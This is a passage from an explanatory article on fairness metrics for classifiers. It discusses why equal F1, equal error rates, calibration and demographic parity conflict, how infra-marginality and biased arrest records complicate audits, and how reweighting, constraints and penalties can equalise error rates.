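A similar conflict between equal F1 and equalised odds follows from the formula for F1 in terms of the error rates and the base rate. If recall and the false positive rate are fixed above zero, F1 rises with the base rate, so two groups with different base rates can't have the same recall, false positive rate and F1. The exceptions are when the false positive rate is zero, because the base rate then drops out of the formula, and when recall is zero, because F1 is then zero in any group.

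Equal F1 is compatible with equal recall alone, but the pair has a price. Since F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, groups that match on F1 and recall must also match on precision. Chouldechova's identity then forces their false positive rates apart in proportion to the odds, which are 1 in the high-need school group and 1/9 in the low-need group. These are some of the ways in which both groups could have an F1 of 0.842:

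| Recall in both groups | Precision in both groups | FPR, high-need group | FPR, low-need group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.727 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.800 | 0.889 | 0.100 | 0.011 |
| 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.238 | 0.026 |
| 1.000 | 0.727 | 0.375 | 0.042 |

In every row except the first, where the model wrongly flags nobody, a child who would stay at school is nine times as likely to be flagged if they are in the high-need group. The flag brings a grant, so this error benefits the child. In a fraud model with the same numbers, honest people in the group with more fraud would face nine times the risk of a needless investigation.

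Two groups can also have equal F1 and equal false positive rates, but then their recall must differ. If the false positive rate is 0.05 and F1 is 0.6 in both groups, recall must be 0.45 in the high-need group and 0.62 in the low-need group, with precision of 0.90 and 0.58 respectively. The model then misses more than half of the leavers in the group where leaving is more common. Some F1 targets are impossible at a given false positive rate. At a rate of 0.1, the low-need group's F1 can't exceed 0.690 even if the model finds every leaver.

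The conflict is less strict for macro-F1. When the error rates are equal, a higher base rate raises the positive class's F1 and lowers the negative class's, and the two effects can cancel. For example, with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2, groups with base rates of 0.4 and 0.6 both have a macro-F1 of 0.795.

Equal macro-F1 is poor evidence of equal errors. COMPAS has a macro-F1 of 0.634 for Black defendants and 0.646 for white defendants, so an auditor using that metric would have found almost no disparity, even though one group's false positive rate was nearly twice the other's. An auditor using F1 with reoffending as the positive class would have concluded that COMPAS worked better for Black defendants.

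### Criteria that can hold together

The theorems rule out particular combinations of criteria but leave many others possible. Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined seven common criteria, including demographic parity, equal recall, equal false positive rates, equal precision and equal accuracy. They called a combination possible if it leaves the model some real freedom over a range of unequal base rates. Every pair met this definition. They found twelve combinations that cannot include any further criterion, seven with two criteria and five with three.

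Even when two criteria are compatible, a good model may not be able to meet both. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020), in *Fairness Metrics*, worked out what demographic parity and equal precision require together. The model must flag the same share of each group, and the same share of those flags must be right, so true positives make up the same share of each group. Recall must then be inversely proportional to the base rate, which makes it lower in the group with the higher base rate. In the school example, the high-need group's recall could be only a fifth of the low-need group's, so a model that found 80 of the 100 leavers in the low-need group would have to miss 420 of the 500 in the other.

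Demographic parity and equalised odds conflict more sharply. The share of a group that the model flags is π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR. If both error rates are equal across groups, the difference in this share is

(π₁ − π₂)·(TPR − FPR),

a result that del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020), in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*, derive along with the other impossibility results. It is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR = FPR, which means that the model flags positives and negatives at the same rate and is no better than a lottery.

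Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, reach the same conclusion graphically and illustrate it with an invented bank that preselects mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers would repay on time, compared with a tenth of the young workers. If the bank preselected 30 per cent of each group at random, it would satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds. If it used a model with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in both groups, it would preselect 33 per cent of the experienced workers and 17 per cent of the young ones.

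Many legal and professional frameworks rely on demographic parity because an auditor can check it without knowing the true outcomes, such as who would have repaid a loan. Bargh and colleagues at the Dutch justice ministry recommend comparing the groups' base rates before using it. Where base rates differ, enforcing demographic parity on an informative model makes its error rates unequal. But measuring base rates requires knowing the true outcomes, so this advice is hard to follow in the cases where demographic parity is most convenient.

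### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) showed that calibration and equal error rates can coexist if calibration applies to the scores and equalised odds applies only to the decisions made from them. In the school example, where error rates are equal, 88.9 per cent of flagged children and 18.2 per cent of unflagged children in the high-need group would leave. In the low-need group, the figures are 47.1 and 2.4 per cent. If each child's score is the percentage for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated, and any single threshold between 0.182 and 0.471 reproduces the original flags, with equal error rates.

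Kleinberg's theorem still holds, because the average score of the leavers is 0.75 in one group and 0.38 in the other. But this difference doesn't affect who gets a grant, which depends only on which side of the threshold a score falls. Precision also remains unequal, as Chouldechova's identity requires.

The method works only if, in every group, the share of positives is at or above the threshold among flagged people and below it among the rest. The model in the example would fail at a threshold of 0.5, because only 47.1 per cent of the flagged low-need children would leave. More informative data make these conditions easier to meet. The result depends on everyone using the threshold the designers expected, and the disparity could return if judges choose their own. Reich and Vijaykumar offer a version that works with a range of thresholds but is somewhat less accurate.

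They applied the method to the Broward County scores with a threshold of 0.54, and it removed the racial differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. The method has to change some scores at random to do this, and a defendant might reasonably object to that. They also simulated a lender using American survey data, and required only equal recall. The most accurate model approved 79.5 per cent of creditworthy people with higher education and 66.1 per cent of those without. The adjusted model approved 72.7 per cent of both groups, and the lender's expected loss rose by about 3 per cent.

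### Approximate parity

Exact equality is a stricter target than most organisations would set. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what becomes possible if metrics may differ by a few percentage points. For equal accuracy and equal error rates there is an exact answer. Let γ be the tolerance on each metric and δ the gap in base rates, with δ at least 2γ. The share of all possible pairs of false positive and false negative rates that can meet the three tolerances is

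4γ/δ − 4γ²/δ².

With a tolerance of 5 points and base rates 20 points apart, this comes to 0.75, because only models whose false positive and false negative rates are far apart exceed the tolerance. When both groups have the same error rates, their accuracy differs by the base-rate gap δ times the difference between those two rates. The figure counts useless models as well as good ones, so it measures how much is mathematically possible, not how easy a good model is to build.

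Precision is harder to analyse, so Bell and colleagues counted solutions by computer. When they allowed precision and both error rates to differ between groups by up to 5 percentage points, they found many solutions for base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20. Broward County's gap is 12 points. On ProPublica's base rates, the identity would allow precision of 0.64 for Black defendants and 0.59 for white defendants, recall of 0.45 and 0.50, and false positive rates of 0.27 and 0.23. All three gaps are within 5 points, but recall for Black defendants would be far below COMPAS's 0.72.

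The team then tested 32 combinations of a prediction task and a demographic attribute from five real datasets. For each combination, a solver looked for a list of people to flag that kept all three metrics equal across groups within a small tolerance, with 30 per cent of the flags wrong. Only three combinations had no solution at any list length. Whether a solution existed did not depend only on the size of the base-rate gap. In a task about commuting times, base rates across racial groups ranged from 49 to 69 per cent, and solutions existed for lists of 5 to 55 per cent of the population. In a task about results in a German-language exam, the base rates were 27 per cent for rural pupils and 9 per cent for urban ones, and no solution existed.

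The solver had access to the true outcomes when it selected whom to flag, which weakens this evidence. A model that has to predict those outcomes may not be able to produce even a similar list. Bell and colleagues say that finding models that can do so is an open problem.

A tolerance in percentage points can also allow a large relative difference. If both school groups had precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.8, the false positive rate would be 0.042 in the high-need group and 0.005 in the other. The gap is under 4 points, so the model would pass, but it would wrongly flag stayers in the high-need group nine times as often. This is more likely when a model flags few people, because its false positive rates are then usually low in every group. Whether the difference matters depends on whether one cares about the number of extra people harmed or the ratio of the risks.

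### Gaps that narrow together

The theorems only rule out certain end points, so improving one metric doesn't always worsen another. Suppose the school model starts with a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1 in the high-need group, but 0.6 and 0.15 in the low-need group. The city then collects better data on the low-need children, which raises their recall to 0.8 and lowers their false positive rate to 0.1.

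| Gap between the groups | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.20 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 0.05 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| F1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

All four gaps shrink, and nobody in the high-need group loses anything. But from this point on, as long as the model makes some false positives, the city can't close the remaining gaps in precision and F1 without making the error rates unequal again. The theorems don't show whether it should, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

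## Are unequal error rates a sign of unfairness?

The impossibility theorems do not establish which of the conflicting gaps, if any, are unfair. Critics of error-rate parity argue that a model can treat every individual alike and still make more errors of one kind in one group, because risk is distributed differently across groups. Defenders answer that people choose what data to collect and which outcomes to record, and that some of those choices are unjust. Each side is right about some gaps, but an auditor can rarely tell from the error rates alone which argument applies to a given gap.

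### Equal risks, unequal error rates

Suppose a model gives everyone in two groups a score of either 0.6 or 0.2. The scores are accurate in each group, so 60 per cent of the people who score 0.6 turn out positive, as do 20 per cent of those who score 0.2. Everyone faces the same threshold of 0.5. The groups differ only in how many people have each score.

| | Group A (1,000) | Group B (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
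| People at risk 0.6, all flagged | 500 | 200 |
| People at risk 0.2, none flagged | 500 | 800 |
| True positives | 300 | 120 |
| False positives | 200 | 80 |
| False negatives | 100 | 160 |
| True negatives | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| False positive rate | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Precision | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The model wrongly flags a third of the negatives in group A and a ninth of those in group B, although it always treats people with the same risk the same way. The gap arises because more of the negatives in group A had a high risk score. In group A, 200 of the 600 negatives had a score of 0.6, compared with 80 of the 720 in group B.

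Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. A decision maker who is harsher on one group flags its members at a lower risk than others, which shows up in the marginal cases, the people whose risk is right at the threshold. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they also depend on how many clear and unclear cases each group contains.

Equalising both error rates in this example would mean treating people with the same risk differently. The way to do it with the fewest errors is to stop flagging 167 of the 500 high-risk people in group A and start flagging 100 of the 800 low-risk people in group B, both chosen at random. Both groups would then have a recall of 0.5 and a false positive rate of 0.22. Total errors would rise from 540 to 633, and F1 would still differ, at 0.55 in group A and 0.48 in group B.

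### The argument for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, turned infra-marginality into a general argument against requiring any error metric to be equal across groups. They derive the threshold for detention from its harms and benefits. Suppose detaining a defendant before trial does harm c and preventing a violent crime has benefit b. Detaining someone whose risk is r then has an expected net benefit of rb − c, which is positive when r is above c/b, so c/b is the threshold. If the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of a detention, the threshold is 0.5. If the harms and benefits are the same for everyone, moving the threshold for one group means either detaining people when that does more harm than good, or releasing people when detaining them would do more good than harm.

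"The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" (2018) illustrates the harm with the Broward County records used in the COMPAS dispute, predicting arrests for violent offences. The recorded arrest rates were 21 per cent for Black defendants and 12 per cent for white defendants. Assuming that the best threshold for detention was a 25 per cent risk, the least harmful way to equalise false positive rates was to use thresholds of 31 per cent for Black defendants and 17 per cent for white defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two thresholds the other way round, but its conclusions only make sense in this order.) Both groups could end up worse off, because courts would detain some white defendants whose risk did not justify it and release some higher-risk Black defendants. Since most victims of violent crime know their attacker, much of the harm from those releases would fall on Black communities.

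This conclusion depends on the harms and benefits being the same for everybody. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant might do more social damage than detaining a white one, which could justify a higher threshold for Black defendants. They are therefore arguing for working out harms and benefits explicitly, which leads to a single threshold only if these are equal across groups.

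Corbett-Davies and Goel also dispute the claim by Hardt and colleagues that error-rate parity rewards decision makers for gathering better data. In Broward County, the predictions were no worse for Black defendants than for white defendants. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender, was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants. They then blurred the Black defendants' scores by averaging high-risk and low-risk people together. The false positive rate fell, and it matched the white rate when the AUC had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court could therefore equalise false positive rates by knowing less about Black defendants. The blurred scores would still fail equalised odds, which also requires equal recall. Recall is far above the false positive rate for white defendants, but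 it can't be for Black defendants when their AUC is only 0.57.

Better training doesn't remove the conflict either. *The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proved that as a learned score gets closer to the best possible one, it violates equalised odds more strongly. This result concerns learning from a given set of features when base rates differ, so it is consistent with perfect prediction satisfying equalised odds. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) showed that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers come closer to treating equal risks equally, both overall and within each group.

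In a 2023 expansion of the 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argued that fairness constraints often produce policies that nobody should want. In their college admissions example, several popular constraints lead to a class that is both less diverse and less academically prepared than one the college could have admitted by pursuing those two aims directly. They also mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups.

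A single threshold is fair only if the scores it applies to are fair. COMPAS ignored sex, and in Broward County women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five. Using the same cutoff for both would have meant detaining women who were less likely to reoffend than some of the men released. Calibration doesn't guarantee fairness either. A bank could score applicants only by neighbourhood and ignore income and credit history. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race, yet the bank would refuse creditworthy Black applicants who live in poorer areas. Corbett-Davies and Goel raise both problems themselves and conclude that scores should use all available relevant information.

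### What causal structure predicts

Whether the best possible model has equal error rates depends on why the groups differ. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this using causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The features may cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, or the outcome may cause the features, as an infection causes a fever. In either setting, groups can differ in the cause or the effect, which gives four basic cases. The last two columns describe a model that returns the true probability of the outcome given a person's features, but not their group.

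| Setting | How the groups differ | Does a score mean the same in each group? | Is equalised odds guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group smokes more, but smoking is equally dangerous for both | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | Both smoke equally, but an unmeasured factor makes one group sicker | No | No |
| Label shift | The infection is more common in one group, but causes the same symptoms | No | Yes |
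| Presentation shift | The infection is equally common, but causes different symptoms | No | No |

If the model also has each person's group as an input, its scores mean the same thing in every group in all four settings, but equalised odds is no longer guaranteed in any of them. Error rates may still happen to match, but a gap between them doesn't show that the model is badly made, because a gap can appear even with plentiful, representative data and the best possible model.

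Label shift shows what is at stake. In one of their simulations, a condition affects half of one group and a tenth of the other, and a single test result follows the same bell curve among sick people in both groups. The error rates of the ideal model, at a threshold of 0.5, follow from the settings of that simulation:

| | Group unknown | Group known: common condition | Group known: rare condition |
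|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.72 in both | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| False positive rate | 0.08 in both | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Giving the model each patient's group lowers the overall error rate from 18 to 16 per cent where the condition is common, and from 10 to 7 per cent where it is rare. By the standard of Corbett-Davies and Goel, this is an improvement for both groups. But the model now misses more than half of the sick people in the group where the condition is rare, including some who would have been treated with the same test result if they had been in the other group. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a needless treatment. If a missed case is much worse, the threshold of 0.5 is too high for everybody, and lowering it would find more sick people in both groups.

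Pfohl and colleagues propose a way to check whether a gap reflects a difference between the groups themselves. They weight the whole population to match one group on some variable, then compare the model's performance on the weighted population with its performance on that group. In the example with two scores, 700 of the 2,000 people have a score of 0.6. When those people are weighted to make up half the population, as they do in group A, the population's false positive rate is 0.33, the same as group A's. The different mix of scores therefore explains the whole gap. If some of the gap had remained, people with the same score would have had different outcome rates in different groups.

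The method was tested on Californian census records from 2013 to 2018, grouped by race and ethnicity. One task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict whether someone on a low income had public health insurance. For income, differences in the recorded features explained much of the gap between groups. For insurance they generally didn't, and adding race or ethnicity to the model's inputs improved its predictions for nearly every group, so people from different groups with similar records had different chances of having public insurance.

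The method can also pass a bad model. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores group membership passes the check on features however poor it is, because it treats people with the same features the same way in both groups. Weighting by score would likewise pass the bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood. And if the features nearly identify each person's group, the weighted population consists almost entirely of one group, so the check compares that group with itself. Pfohl and colleagues recommend using weighting alongside the ordinary comparison of groups, and choosing the variable to weight by from knowledge of how the data arose.

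### Coins and people

Differing base rates feature in most arguments about infra-marginality, but they may not be the whole problem. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) describes a case where base rates are equal. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. To predict whose coin will land heads, an algorithm uses the number on the label as its score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

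| | Room A (20 people) | Room B (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 | 10 |
| False positive rate | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| False negative rate | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

No algorithm could do better, and this one doesn't use information about the rooms, so Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair. Yet it violates ten of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, including equal error rates, equal precision and demographic parity. It satisfies only calibration within groups. This one counterexample is enough to show that none of the ten is necessary for fairness.

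Hedden's argument is logically hard to resist, but it helps an auditor less, because an auditor has to decide what a gap means without knowing whether the labels are as good as they could be. Suppose each room has 200 people, and room B has the same coins as room A, 120 with a 0.75 chance of heads and 80 with a 0.125 chance, but damp has smudged room B's labels. The algorithm can only sort room B's coins into two piles of 100. The first contains 76 of the 0.75 coins and 24 of the others, so 60 per cent land heads. The second contains 44 and 56, so 40 per cent do. Every score, error rate and calibration figure is the same as in Hedden's original case, but room B gets worse predictions because nobody cleaned its labels. Hedden could say that the algorithm is still fair and that whoever kept the coins is at fault, but someone looking only at the statistics still can't distinguish the two cases.

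Hedden accepts that real groups are not like the rooms, because race and sex affect people's lives and the features they acquire, and have been grounds for oppression. He replies that the argument works for any calibrated prediction, even about loans or crime, if people are assigned to rooms at random. But random assignment would make two large rooms nearly identical, so big gaps would be rare. A persistent gap between two large groups therefore means that membership is related to the outcome, the features or how well the features predict the outcome, and it is reasonable to ask why. Hedden allows that violating a criterion may be prima facie evidence of unfairness, and says the strength of that evidence depends partly on how many clear and unclear cases each group has.

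Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi argue in a published reply that predictions based on facts about an individual are morally different from predictions based on data about similar individuals. The two may therefore need different fairness constraints, they argue in the reply, which is summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023). A coin's label describes that particular coin, whereas most predictions about people come from data on other people who resemble them. This distinction makes sense of the smudged coins. A score of 0.6 for a loan applicant describes how applicants with similar records have behaved, and a bank with different data would have compared her with different people.

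Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues specifically against equal false positive rates as a fairness target, because a group's rate isn't the risk that each innocent member faces. In the example, group A's rate is three times group B's, but someone with a score of 0.6 gets flagged in either group and someone with 0.2 in neither, so nobody has a reason to prefer being in group B. Long accepts that false positive rates can matter indirectly.

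This works only if a person's score would stay the same in the other group. It doesn't cover the model that was given each patient's group, because some sick patients in the group with the rarer condition would have had a higher score in the other group. There is also a deeper disagreement about which people count as alike. Long compares people with the same risk, as far as the decision maker can tell. Under the principle of fair equality of chances, the comparison is between people who are equally innocent or equally needy, whatever their score. A judge can't act on the second comparison because she doesn't know who is innocent, but a legislature choosing between two risk tools can, because past cases show how many innocent people in each group each tool would have flagged.

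Hellman's view avoids some of these objections, because she treats unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives only as a reason for suspicion. Loi and Heitz point out that this is compatible with the coin case. Still, her measure is as sensitive to infra-marginality as the others. In the example with two scores, group A has 2 false positives per false negative and group B has 0.5, despite the single threshold. A gap is stronger evidence of unfairness the more often unfair models produce gaps of that size compared with fair ones. It is therefore weak evidence when base rates are far apart, since nearly every fair model will then have a gap, and much stronger evidence when the groups have similar base rates and similar features. Hellman adds that making algorithms more accurate would lessen the unfairness, and that American law allows more use of race for this purpose than many developers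 assume.

Calibration is the only criterion that Hedden's case does not rule out, but it has its own critics. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people don't think a hiring process is unfairly biased just because it is uncalibrated, and sees no clear reason to judge algorithms differently. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether a lack of calibration is unfair depends on whether it makes anyone worse off. In one of their cases, a recommendation system discriminates because its scores are uncalibrated and members of one group can expect worse results from relying on them. In another, a decision maker uses uncalibrated scores, but neither group loses, because the error rates are equal and because of how the decisions affect people in that case. Everyone also belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated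 for some but not others. COMPAS, for example, was nearly calibrated by race but not by sex. Only a perfect predictor is calibrated within every group that one could define.

The best argument for equal error rates may concern how people respond to them. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) points out that unequal error rates can affect who applies for a job and who invests in the skills for it. Suppose the flag in the first example is a job offer and the positives are qualified applicants. Becoming qualified raises a person's chance of an offer from the false positive rate to the recall, a gain of 0.42 in group A but only 0.32 in group B. Members of group B therefore have less reason to train, and if fewer do, the difference in base rates that caused the gap will grow. A single threshold can thus keep a group's prospects low for many years, even though it is fair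 to the applicants of any one year. Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that such long-run effects can justify different standards for different groups, but doubt that error-rate parity is the right way to set them.

### Gaps that better data could close

Some gaps have causes that a developer can remove. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts, so that the gap between groups is the sum of three differences:

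error gap = difference in noise + difference in bias + difference in variance.

- Variance is the error that comes from learning on one particular sample instead of another. It is usually larger for a small group, and more training data reduces it.
- Bias, in this statistical sense, is the error that remains because the model is too simple to capture a group's pattern, however much data it has. For example, a model with one straight-line relationship for everybody may fit the majority well and a minority badly. A more flexible model can help.
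- Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. More people and more flexible models can't reduce it, but better features can.

The split matters because each cause has a different remedy. Chen and colleagues used learning curves, which show how error falls as the training set grows, to estimate how much more data would help each group. If one group's curve is still falling steeply, part of the gap comes from having too little data for that group. If both curves are flat, collecting more of the same records would waste money.

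Pfohl and colleagues may have found a case of too little data in their income task. For people in a small category labelled "Other", the scores of a model that ignored race and ethnicity were miscalibrated. Adding race and ethnicity as a feature should have fixed this but didn't, while training a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the shared model had learned too little about such a small group. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite an older example, in which commercial programs had difficulty identifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because the standard photo collections contained so few of them.

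The amount of noise depends on what somebody decided to measure. In the earlier example, 500 people in group A have a score of 0.6, and 300 of them are positive. If one more question on a form divided them into 400 people with a risk of 0.7 and 100 with a risk of 0.2, the same threshold would produce 120 false positives instead of 200. The group's false positive rate would fall from 0.33 to 0.20, closing more than half of the original gap with group B, but the classifier would also miss 20 more positives. Infra-marginality explained the whole gap given the original features, but the size of that gap depended on which features the form collected.

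If a developer's neglect causes a model to wrongly flag someone, that person has a complaint even if the other group fares no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes such non-comparative complaints from comparative ones, which are about being treated worse than someone else. A parity gap measures only the comparative kind, so it can be zero when a developer has neglected both groups equally.

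Careless record-keeping can also create a gap in measured error rates even when the model makes no mistakes. If a group has 500 positives and 500 negatives, and clerks record a tenth of the outcomes in each class wrongly, a perfect model will appear to have a recall of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. In a group with accurate records, the same model would have a recall of 1 and a false positive rate of 0. Retraining the model to remove this gap would make it worse. The remedy is to correct the records.

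### When the labels carry past discrimination

Random label errors are less troubling than errors in a consistent direction. Courts want to know who will reoffend, but they can only observe who is arrested again. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor offences such as drug use. Measured base rates then partly reflect where police focused their attention.

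An example shows how this affects each side's preferred measure. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people, 300 of whom reoffend. The police patrol one neighbourhood heavily and arrest 80 per cent of its reoffenders, but they arrest 50 per cent in the other.

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| True base rate | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Recorded base rate | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| True risk needed to reach a recorded risk of 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
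| Recorded false positive rate of a perfect model | 0.08 | 0.18 |

A score trained on arrests could be perfectly calibrated in both neighbourhoods. With a single threshold of 0.4, it would flag a person in the heavily policed neighbourhood whose true risk of reoffending was 0.6, but not a person with the same risk in the other neighbourhood. The argument for a single threshold fails here because people with equal scores don't have equal risks of reoffending, which is the outcome the court cares about.

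Comparing error rates doesn't help either. A model that flagged every reoffender and nobody else would appear to have a false positive rate more than twice as high in the lightly policed neighbourhood as in the heavily policed one, because uncaught reoffenders appear in the records as innocent. An auditor would think the model was unfair to the less policed group. A developer who equalised these recorded rates could end up flagging more innocent people in the heavily policed neighbourhood.

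Missing cases can also make a calibration test unreliable. Pfohl and colleagues simulated a dataset that included 80 per cent of the negatives in both groups, but only half of the positives in one group and a quarter in the other. On those figures, people with a true risk of 50 per cent would appear to have a risk of 38 per cent in the first group and 24 per cent in the second. A model could fit these data perfectly and pass a calibration test on them, yet underestimate the true risk in both groups, especially the second.

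A partial remedy is to predict an outcome that is recorded more reliably. Corbett-Davies and Goel used arrests for violent offences because researchers believe that these depend less on police discretion. They consider the figures of 21 and 12 per cent approximate, but still evidence of a real difference. They add that the difference results from past social and economic discrimination, but that this doesn't make the risk estimates inaccurate.

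Injustice can affect a base rate in two ways. Discrimination can distort the record, making a group look riskier than it is, or it can harm people in ways that raise their actual risk. The remedy for a distorted record is better measurement. For the second kind of injustice, Hedden recommends changing something other than the prediction, such as how courts act on it or the social conditions behind it. He compares this to a city that charges drivers to enter at rush hour and cuts taxes for low earners, instead of designing a complicated charge to solve both traffic and inequality. He admits that the people who build a risk tool often can't change anything else. An auditor can't tell the two kinds of injustice apart by comparing error rates on recorded outcomes, because offences the police missed are also missing from the test data.

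## How is a model trained to equalise F1 or error rates?

A developer who wants equal error rates can change the training data, the training method or how an organisation turns the model's scores into decisions. Any of these can shrink a gap in recall or false positive rates between groups. Equal F1 is harder to train for. A model that reaches either kind of parity on its training data may lose it on new people.

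### Reweighting the training data

The simplest method leaves the learning algorithm alone and makes some training examples count for more than others. In a common version, each example gets the weight P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome), which makes group and outcome statistically independent in the weighted data. Together, the two school groups contain 2,000 children, of whom 600 would leave:

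| | Children | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-need, would leave | 500 | 0.60 | 300 |
| High-need, would stay | 500 | 1.40 | 700 |
| Low-need, would leave | 100 | 3.00 | 300 |
| Low-need, would stay | 900 | 0.78 | 700 |

Both groups now have a base rate of 0.3, so the model is less likely to use membership of the high-need group, or anything correlated with it, to predict that a child will leave. Amsterdam used reweighting on a model that screened welfare applications for fraud.

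This procedure does not measure the errors of the finished model. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) found that reweighting often left substantial disparity, although no other method they tried was both fairer and more accurate. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2021) explain in *OmniFair* that this happens because error rates depend on predictions as well as outcomes, and there are no predictions before training. Their system therefore trains the model several times, changing the weights after each round until the gap is within a tolerance. They proved that the gap and the accuracy each move in only one direction as the adjustment grows, which makes suitable weights quick to find.

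### Constraints and multipliers

Agarwal and colleagues' reductions approach looks for the most accurate classifier whose gap stays within a tolerance ε. It turns this into a series of ordinary training runs by means of a Lagrange multiplier λ, which works as a price on breaking the constraint:

L = error + λ · (gap − ε).

If the target is equal recall, the method runs as follows:

1. Train a model with no constraint and measure recall in each group.
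2. If the gap is larger than ε, raise λ.
3. Convert λ into a cost for each kind of mistake on each training example, and train again with those costs.
4. Repeat until neither another model nor another λ would improve the result by much. The final classifier picks one of the trained models at random each time it makes a decision.

Suppose recall is lower in the low-need group. Ordinary training gives every mistake a weight of 1. If the method raises the weight of missing a low-need leaver to 1.5, it lowers the weight of missing a high-need leaver to 0.9. The second change is a fifth of the first because the high-need group has five times as many leavers and the changes must cancel out overall. The weights for children who would stay don't change unless the city also wants equal false positive rates.

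Picking between models at random can equalise recall even if no single model of that type does. One model may have too little recall in the low-need group and another too much, but a mixture of the two can have equal recall across groups. Randomising also makes it possible to guarantee that the result is the most accurate randomised classifier within the constraint, apart from sampling error and an optimisation error that shrinks with more rounds. For developers who want to avoid random decisions, Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that searches a grid of multipliers and returns a single model. For equalised odds among four groups, the grid would have six dimensions, and they consider searching it too computationally demanding.

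The tolerance can mislead because it limits how far each group's rate may be from the overall rate. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standard summaries of such methods, points out that the gap between two groups can therefore be up to twice the tolerance.

Agarwal and colleagues compared methods on income, reoffending, bar exam and occupation data. Nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The main exception was on the occupation data, from a Dutch census, where errors rose the most in relative terms.

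### Penalties on the gap

A developer can also add the gap to the training loss and minimise loss + c · gap, where c is a penalty weight the developer chooses. This suits neural networks, which learn by many tiny adjustments. But a tiny adjustment usually changes nobody's decision, so the measured gap doesn't change and can't show which adjustments would reduce it. Developers therefore replace the share of people flagged with a soft rate, such as the average score.

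Soft rates can be equal across groups when the actual rates, computed after thresholding, are not. For example, two groups might each have 100 leavers, with a threshold of 0.5. If every leaver in the first group scores 0.6, while in the second 60 score 0.9 and 40 score 0.15, the average is 0.6 in both. The penalty is therefore zero, even though recall is 1 in the first group and 0.6 in the second.

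Yaghini, Menart and colleagues (2025), in *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning*, use soft rates with a setting that brings them closer to real counts. They return to multipliers so that the developer can state the largest acceptable gap directly, whereas finding a suitable c takes trial and error. Their method also protects the privacy of people in the training data by adding random noise to the group counts at each step. This kind of privacy generally rules out exact equality, so they only require the gap to stay within a tolerance.

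Penalties can also waste performance. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) trained models on three samples of American employment records, with men and women as the groups and a penalty based on treating similar individuals similarly. Another model could have reduced the loss for one sex without raising it for the other. They instead propose training on a weighted average of the groups' losses and searching for the weights that give the best value of the chosen fairness metric. Training for the worst-served group is another way of setting such weights. A model trained on such an average can't reduce one group's training loss without raising another's. This guarantee doesn't extend to recall or F1, and some of the gap between groups may remain.

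### Group thresholds and lotteries

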